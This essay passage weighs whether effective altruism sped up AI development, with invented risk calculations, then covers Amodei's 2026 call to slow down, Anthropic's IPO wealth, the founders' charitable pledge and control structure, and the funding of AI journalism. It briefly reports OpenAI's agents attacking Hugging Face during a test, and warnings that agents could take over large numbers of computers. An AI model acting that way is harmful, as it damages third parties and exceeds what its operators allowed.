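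*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defends Anthropic's decision to compete. Amodei argues that if careful people refuse to build AI, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian governments get the technology first, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore looked for a "middle way". It aimed to show that a company could build carefully and still make money, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

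This works only if Anthropic's models are good enough to attract customers, because otherwise its rivals can ignore it. But every improvement that makes Anthropic worth copying also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Whether the company makes the world safer depends on whether they copy its precautions faster than its capabilities. henryaj fears they copy the capabilities faster, and notes that a Chinese laboratory has released a free model that people consider nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the price.

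Anthropic held back at least once. henryaj mentions that it had a private version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and treats this as further evidence that Anthropic was building what it feared. But ChatGPT set off the public race, although Anthropic's later models probably added to the pressure. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would still have released ChatGPT and Google would still have responded.

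It is also unclear how much the movement shaped Amodei's career. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he began as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up the search for treatments. He began working on its risks a little later, and asked himself whether he should be in the field at all. If his memory is accurate, he would probably have built large models even without effective altruism. The movement did give him colleagues, a cause and perhaps some legitimacy, and a critic could still blame it for not asking him to stop.

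He decided to stay because he thought the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people who build AI, and he objects to comparing their work to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. If someone is going to build AI anyway, this is a good reason for careful people to do it. It is a weaker reason to speed up, because the risk also depends on other people's choices about laws and safeguards, which take time.

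henryaj compares all this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build the weapon only when he believed that Germany was building one. The essay argues that safety researchers went straight to the second step, although it is not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models. The comparison is fair up to a point. But Szilard's secrecy depended on other physicists keeping quiet too, and a safety researcher who kept a scaling law secret would have needed the same restraint from everyone at Google.

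### How many months cancel a cut in risk?

People close to the movement did some things that sped up AI. The charge that the movement defeated itself also requires that the lost time did more harm than its safety work did good. A defender can accept the first claim while rejecting the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 10% without the movement and that its safety work lowers this to 9%. Suppose also that each extra month before dangerous AI arrives reduces the risk slightly by giving people more time to prepare. Dividing the one percentage point gained by the reduction per month gives the number of lost months that would cancel the movement's safety work.

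| Reduction in risk from one extra month (invented) | Lost time that cancels a cut from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | 50 months |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 months |
| 0.5 percentage points | 2 months |

Christiano's estimate of a few days' speedup would not outweigh the benefit in any of these cases. The critic's estimate of 8–16 weeks for the whole of ChatGPT would outweigh it only in the last. If Amodei's push for GPT-3 brought dangerous AI forward by a full year, that alone would outweigh the benefit in the last two. If the safety work had lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, every figure in the right-hand column would be a tenth as large.

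Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so losing a month later matters more than losing one early. If a discovery in 2020 brought every later model forward by four months, researchers would lose four months at the beginning, when they had only weak models to study, but would have as long as before between one generation and the next. A race that makes companies release each generation sooner takes away the later months. By this reasoning, the movement should worry less about having invented RLHF in 2017 than about having helped to create rivals under pressure to release quickly.

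Nobody knows the real numbers for either side of the calculation, but the reply that others would have got there soon is a claim about the size of the loss, so it needs an estimate as much as the charge does. Christiano objected that critics tend to credit so many separate events with large effects that the effects add up to more than all the progress that occurred. That warning is useful, but such a total isn't always a mistake, because when two people are both needed to push a car, each is responsible for its moving at all.

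### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons: AI was starting to help build its own successors, which could carry progress beyond human control, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* wrongly says the agents belonged to a joint project of the two companies.) Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

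Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would get employee-like access inside each leading company. Next, companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, there would be an agreement that included authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

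Critics can find support in the essay. Amodei, who once wanted all ten thousand chips for one model, now values time highly enough to make past haste look harmful. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If 18 extra months cut the risk from 10% to 5%, each month would be worth about 0.28 percentage points, and losing less than four months would cancel the one-point benefit in the example above.

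His answer is that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and that researchers could not have learned the same things from GPT-2. On that view, a month in 2026 is far more useful than a month in 2019, and the best time to slow down is now. The argument is consistent, but it is also convenient for someone who has already built the models. He still has to show that Anthropic will actually slow down.

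The essay creates another problem for defenders. If rivals would soon have made the same discoveries, no single company could have slowed AI much by holding back, and only an agreement could have done so. Amodei now wants an agreement, but agreements are easier to reach with fewer parties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy named two organisations at the front of the field. In November 2026 Amodei wrote of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and Anthropic is one of them. Defenders can reply that nobody would have signed an agreement in 2017, when the systems could do little harm, and that it took a real attack to persuade Altman.

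Altman's promise is the best evidence so far for the race to the top. Within days, a rival had copied Anthropic's offer to give evaluators access to its systems, an offer no one outside the industry could have made. This counts against the view that the movement should have kept out of AI companies. But the companies have promised only to admit evaluators, which is much easier than releasing a weaker model than a competitor's.

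Governments may prevent the rest of the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. henryaj would prefer an international agreement to slow or pause, but thinks it is probably better for America to lead while the race lasts. So the accuser and the accused now want fairly similar things, and disagree mainly about how the race began.

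That disagreement matters less for a donor deciding what to fund today. The Forum participant who raised the story about DeepMind's founders pointed out that safety work can be valuable from now on even if earlier efforts did more harm than good. The donor would still want to know whether a new project will make AI more capable, and whether its staff are likely to end up at a company competing to build advanced AI.

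Musk also endorsed Amodei's call. But he added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

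## Anthropic's wealth, 2025–2026: the charge of self-interest renewed

In 2015 the movement's defenders could answer the charge of self-interest by pointing out that computer scientists could earn more at a technology company than in safety research. By 2026 several people with roots in the movement owned large stakes in Anthropic, itself a technology company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed Giving What We Can's pledge as a student in 2010. When Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, he held about $20 billion of them at the offer price.

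Robert Wiblin's point that people with a stake in a claim may still be right applies to billionaires as much as to programmers. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of what happens inside the company, so they have good reason to ask what its leaders gain from being believed.

### From staff buybacks to a public company

Some employees became rich before the listing. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. In February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion, current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in total.

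Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. In November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the first trade, at $111.50, raised the valuation to about $2 trillion. The shares later fell below the offer price, then closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

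The seven founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of shares at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Much of the wealth therefore belongs to firms with no particular tie to effective altruism.

Several early investors in Anthropic had ties to effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The Associated Press repeated the statement in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL. The New York Post names Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn as other early investors but doesn't say how much either invested.

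### The value of the founders' promise

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. He and the other six founders have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the promise at $37.8 billion, using Anthropic's February valuation and Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. On that estimate, the founders would keep about $9.5 billion, or $1.35 billion each.

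The prospectus allows a better calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reprints its figures for 30 September, when each founder held between 241 and 245 million shares, for a total of about 1.70 billion.

| Share price or valuation | Founders' shares | Promised to charity | Kept | Kept by each founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, company worth $380 billion | $47 billion | $37.8 billion | $9.5 billion | $1.35 billion |
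| Offer price, $83 | $141 billion | $113 billion | $28 billion | $4.0 billion |
| First trade, $111.50 | $190 billion | $152 billion | $38 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 27 November, $91.88 | $156 billion | $125 billion | $31 billion | $4.5 billion |

The Associated Press, using the offer price, values the promise at $112 billion, which is almost the same amount. This is about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

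A founder who keeps the promise gives up four-fifths of any gain. But the remaining fifth was worth three times as much at the offer price as in February, so the founders still have a lot of money at stake in Anthropic's success. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million before costs. That was only about 1.4% of each founder's shares, but the cash will keep them rich even if the share price collapses.

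### What the promise leaves in place

The prospectus describes the promise as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. They could use a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor set money aside for charity now and choose the recipients later. The founders face restrictions on selling their shares for up to a year, so it is too early to say whether they will keep their word. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

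Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer is better evidence than a promise because, according to their spokesperson, they have already given up the shares. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which nonprofit received them and who runs it.

Anthropic's seven founders could give away 98% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing and still outvote all other shareholders combined on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC, a company they own together, holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, and each founder has an equal say in how to cast them. A founder can stay in Founder LLC while holding only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors.

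The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of decisions that may conflict with their financial interests. Control through the LLC would let the founders delay a dangerous model even if shareholders objected, but also release one that shareholders thought was too dangerous.

The promise also gives the founders an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to prosper. Each $10 rise in the share price adds about $3.4 billion to the shares they expect to keep and $13.6 billion to the shares they have promised to give away. Someone who doesn't care about money but believes the donations will save many lives may want the price to rise even more than a greedy person would. That motive can also distort judgement, and it is harder to notice because it feels like generosity.

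The founders' financial interest favours a moderate position, in which the danger from AI is serious but a careful company can manage it. Their Anthropic shares do well if AI is powerful and customers trust the company to handle it, but would lose much of their value if governments decided that AI was too dangerous for anyone to build. The founders therefore don't simply gain by exaggerating the danger, and critics who accuse Anthropic of spreading panic for profit should explain why its leaders would want enough panic to make governments stop them.

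The company's contracts also give it a financial reason not to delay models. Anthropic has committed to pay about $900 billion, mostly for computing capacity, with about $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could afford to delay a model, but a long delay would be expensive.

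On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In September, two months before the company sold shares, he had taken a risk by calling for the whole industry to slow down. A suspicious reader could answer that a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, much as critics of regulatory capture had argued about licensing. Supporting a slowdown that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be much better evidence of sincerity.

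### Gifts from the people under review

The wealth of Anthropic's staff could also affect the organisations that are supposed to check the company's work. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and when they donate shares to charity, it matches them with more shares. Infobae reports that about half of the employees take part.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the February 2026 revision of its safety policy. The policy recommends that AI companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky noted on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

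Suppose a nonprofit gets 40% of its budget from Anthropic employees. It owns no shares in the company, so it seems to meet the policy's condition, but its director knows that a harsh report could offend these donors. Outsiders could not treat the nonprofit as fully independent, even if the employees were fair-minded and wanted a harsh report. The nonprofit could refuse such gifts, or at least publish how much it receives from the staff of each company it reviews.

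Groups that want to stop AI development worry instead that the new donors will give them nothing. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her group would benefit from the grants, and a funder may think a pause unwise for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. But even if she is wrong about Coefficient, her prediction that Anthropic's staff won't fund such groups is plausible, since few people donate to campaigns to shut down their employer.

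Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell University, thinks money can change charities without anyone asking them to. Nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is", she says in The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude*. She was commenting on the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company plans to commit 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price. Anthropic will own the fund outright. Unlike a charitable foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund and not to use its money for lobbying or politics.

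Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, responded that "Anthropic is playing games here", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see what the fund does.

People in the movement had been preparing for the money and the criticism since at least December 2025. Jeff Kaufman argued that if Anthropic's staff were about to give a great deal to the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before their money arrived than after. He also said that nobody could demand the staff's donations back, even if Anthropic failed, because they had earned their shares legitimately. FTX's customers, by contrast, had a claim on what Bankman-Fried gave away, and some charities had to return it. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving expected more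 press attention and urged organisations to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before it came.

One participant in the EA Forum's discussion of Dylan Matthews's retraction offered another reply, arguing that the movement's early interest in AI may end up funding malaria nets and animal welfare, because it helped lead people who cared about those causes to found or join Anthropic. Some evidence supports this. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. If the money does reach the poor, that will answer the charge that AI displaced them among the movement's priorities, but not the charge that people who profit from AI are bad judges of its dangers.

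### Anthropic and the effective altruism label

Transformer reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism. According to the New York Post, they say they no longer receive money from the movement's foundations.

They have a long history with the movement. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and talking about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* reports that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge and said that giving was a fundamental part of his personal mission to make the world better. In 2014 Giving What We Can widened the pledge from fighting poverty to improving the lives of others in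 general.

Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have signed too. So has Amanda Askell, who was once married to William MacAskill. In 2019 Ben Mann, who later co-founded Anthropic, published a post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Early in 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

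The Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current or former Anthropic employees among the signatories, according to Infobae. That is less than 1% of the current workforce, too few to describe the company's staff in general as effective altruists. But the signatories include three of the seven people who control the company, and people can share the movement's ideas without signing anything.

The Amodeis' distancing from effective altruism is therefore believable as a statement about what they call themselves today, since many people had good reason to drop the name after the FTX fraud. It would be misleading as a claim that the movement had little to do with Anthropic. Likewise, the movement's defenders can't count the founders' $113 billion as a result of effective altruism and also treat Anthropic's interests as none of the movement's concern.

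The founders' donations will be a better guide to their views than the label "effective altruist". In May 2026 Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to bring more support for research on disease and for sharing AI's benefits around the world. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children in the United States. That gift would be hard to justify by the movement's usual comparison with malaria nets.

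### The New York Post and Compact

On 14 May 2026, the New York Post published *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists*, a hostile investigation that mixes reporting with commentary. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told the paper that effective altruists want to be "Superman saving the world" and that their fatal flaw is egoism. Brian Leiter, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, said technology executives love the movement because it doesn't talk about higher taxes or more regulation of their businesses.

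Leiter's remark may explain why some rich people like philanthropy, but it is wrong about AI regulation. Anthropic testified for the Illinois safety law, and Open Philanthropy's grantees had asked Congress to license AI developers. The article also misstates Anthropic's valuation as $183 billion, three months after investors had valued it at $380 billion. It calls Bankman-Fried the movement's largest single benefactor, although Moskovitz and Tuna had given far more.

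Compact's "Misanthropic Altruism", which Pirate Wires (2026) republished on 30 July, makes a nearly opposite complaint. It argues that effective altruists think every sentient being has an equal claim on everyone, and so treat a parent's love for their own child as an evolutionary defect. It says Anthropic's wealth would spread this philosophy, which would end up "dissolving America in the name of humanity". It also says that six grantmakers aligned with the movement spent $1.25 billion in 2025, and predicts billions more from Anthropic's founders and staff.

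This is an argument about ethics, which the facts about share ownership cannot settle. It also fits poorly with the charge of self-interest, because caring too much about distant strangers is a different fault from using them as an excuse to get rich. The Post printed both complaints, also quoting Rebecca Richards of the Philanthropy Roundtable, who said that the movement weakens the impulse to give locally. Both could be true of different people, or of one person at different times, but a critic needs different evidence for each.

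Compact also wrote that the founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth "upon the firm's IPO", but they pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares and set no date. The essay is right that the sums are huge and that people with ties to the movement will influence where some of the money goes.

### Who pays AI reporters

The Post claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms to spread its philosophy. It named three programmes that pay for reporting on AI.

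| Programme | Funding, according to the Post | Link to the movement, according to the Post |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Partly from effective altruist foundations | Funding and endorsement |
| Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network | Largely from George Soros | Endorsement by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence | Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network | Endorsement by the Centre for Effective Altruism |

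The 80 journalists appear to come from all three. If so, the figure includes people whose salaries came from Soros or Omidyar. Recommending a fellowship is also not the same as placing someone in a newsroom. The Post gives no separate number for Tarbell, so readers cannot tell from its article how many reporters the movement has helped to fund.

The Post's more serious claim is that Tarbell pays the full salaries of journalists at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian and NBC News. Tarbell's published rule gives donors "no editorial control" over its work, fellows or grantees. All three programmes say their reporters are impartial, although none answered the Post's questions.

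A rule against editorial control stops a donor from demanding or killing a story, but it doesn't govern who gets a fellowship or which subjects newsrooms can afford to cover. A programme for AI reporters will produce more articles about AI and, like the Horizon fellowships in Congress, will mostly attract people who already think its subject is important. Readers therefore have good reason to want to know who paid a reporter, but the funding doesn't show that a particular article is biased.

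The Post said that the journalists funded by the programmes often criticise AI but also often endorse Anthropic. It gave no examples and did not compare their articles with their colleagues', which would have been a fair test. Its best point concerned the Omidyar Network, which said in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. An organisation that owns part of an AI company and also pays for reporting on the industry has an obvious conflict of interest, whether or not it is connected to effective altruism.

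Transformer offers one example of how funded journalists can handle the problem. Tarbell publishes it and Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Its article on Anthropic's wealth disclosed both facts, as well as donations to Tarbell from Kaufman and another funder mentioned in the article. It also reported Elmore's accusation against Coefficient. Readers had the information they needed to judge the article, though one article can't prove that a publication is independent.

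Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* called for more disclosure before most of these events. In it, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who made the bait-and-switch charge in Techdirt, urged journalists who report fears of uncontrollable AI to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. She complained that reporters rarely mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn or Bankman-Fried, and that they quoted the Future of Life Institute without saying that it had received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

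Her article also explains alarming coverage more simply than the Post does, by pointing out that frightening stories attract readers. A Microsoft executive said that The New York Times' account of a disturbing conversation with the company's chatbot was among the most-read stories in the paper's history. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on the worst that AI might do had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. Editors with those figures would run such stories even if nobody offered to pay a reporter's salary.

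Weiss-Blatt is right that readers should know who funds an advocate. Her question about ideas is harder to apply fairly, and the answer is harder to check than money or employment. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claiming that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Such influence is so widespread that readers would learn little from a note about it, and the note could make an independent scientist look like a paid campaigner.

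The same rule should apply to people who say fears of AI are exaggerated, since many of them work for AI companies or invest in them. A reporter who quotes Amodei on the danger could mention that he held about $20 billion of Anthropic shares at the offer price and has promised to give away 80% of them, and one who quotes a venture capitalist who opposes regulation could name the AI companies that person has invested in.
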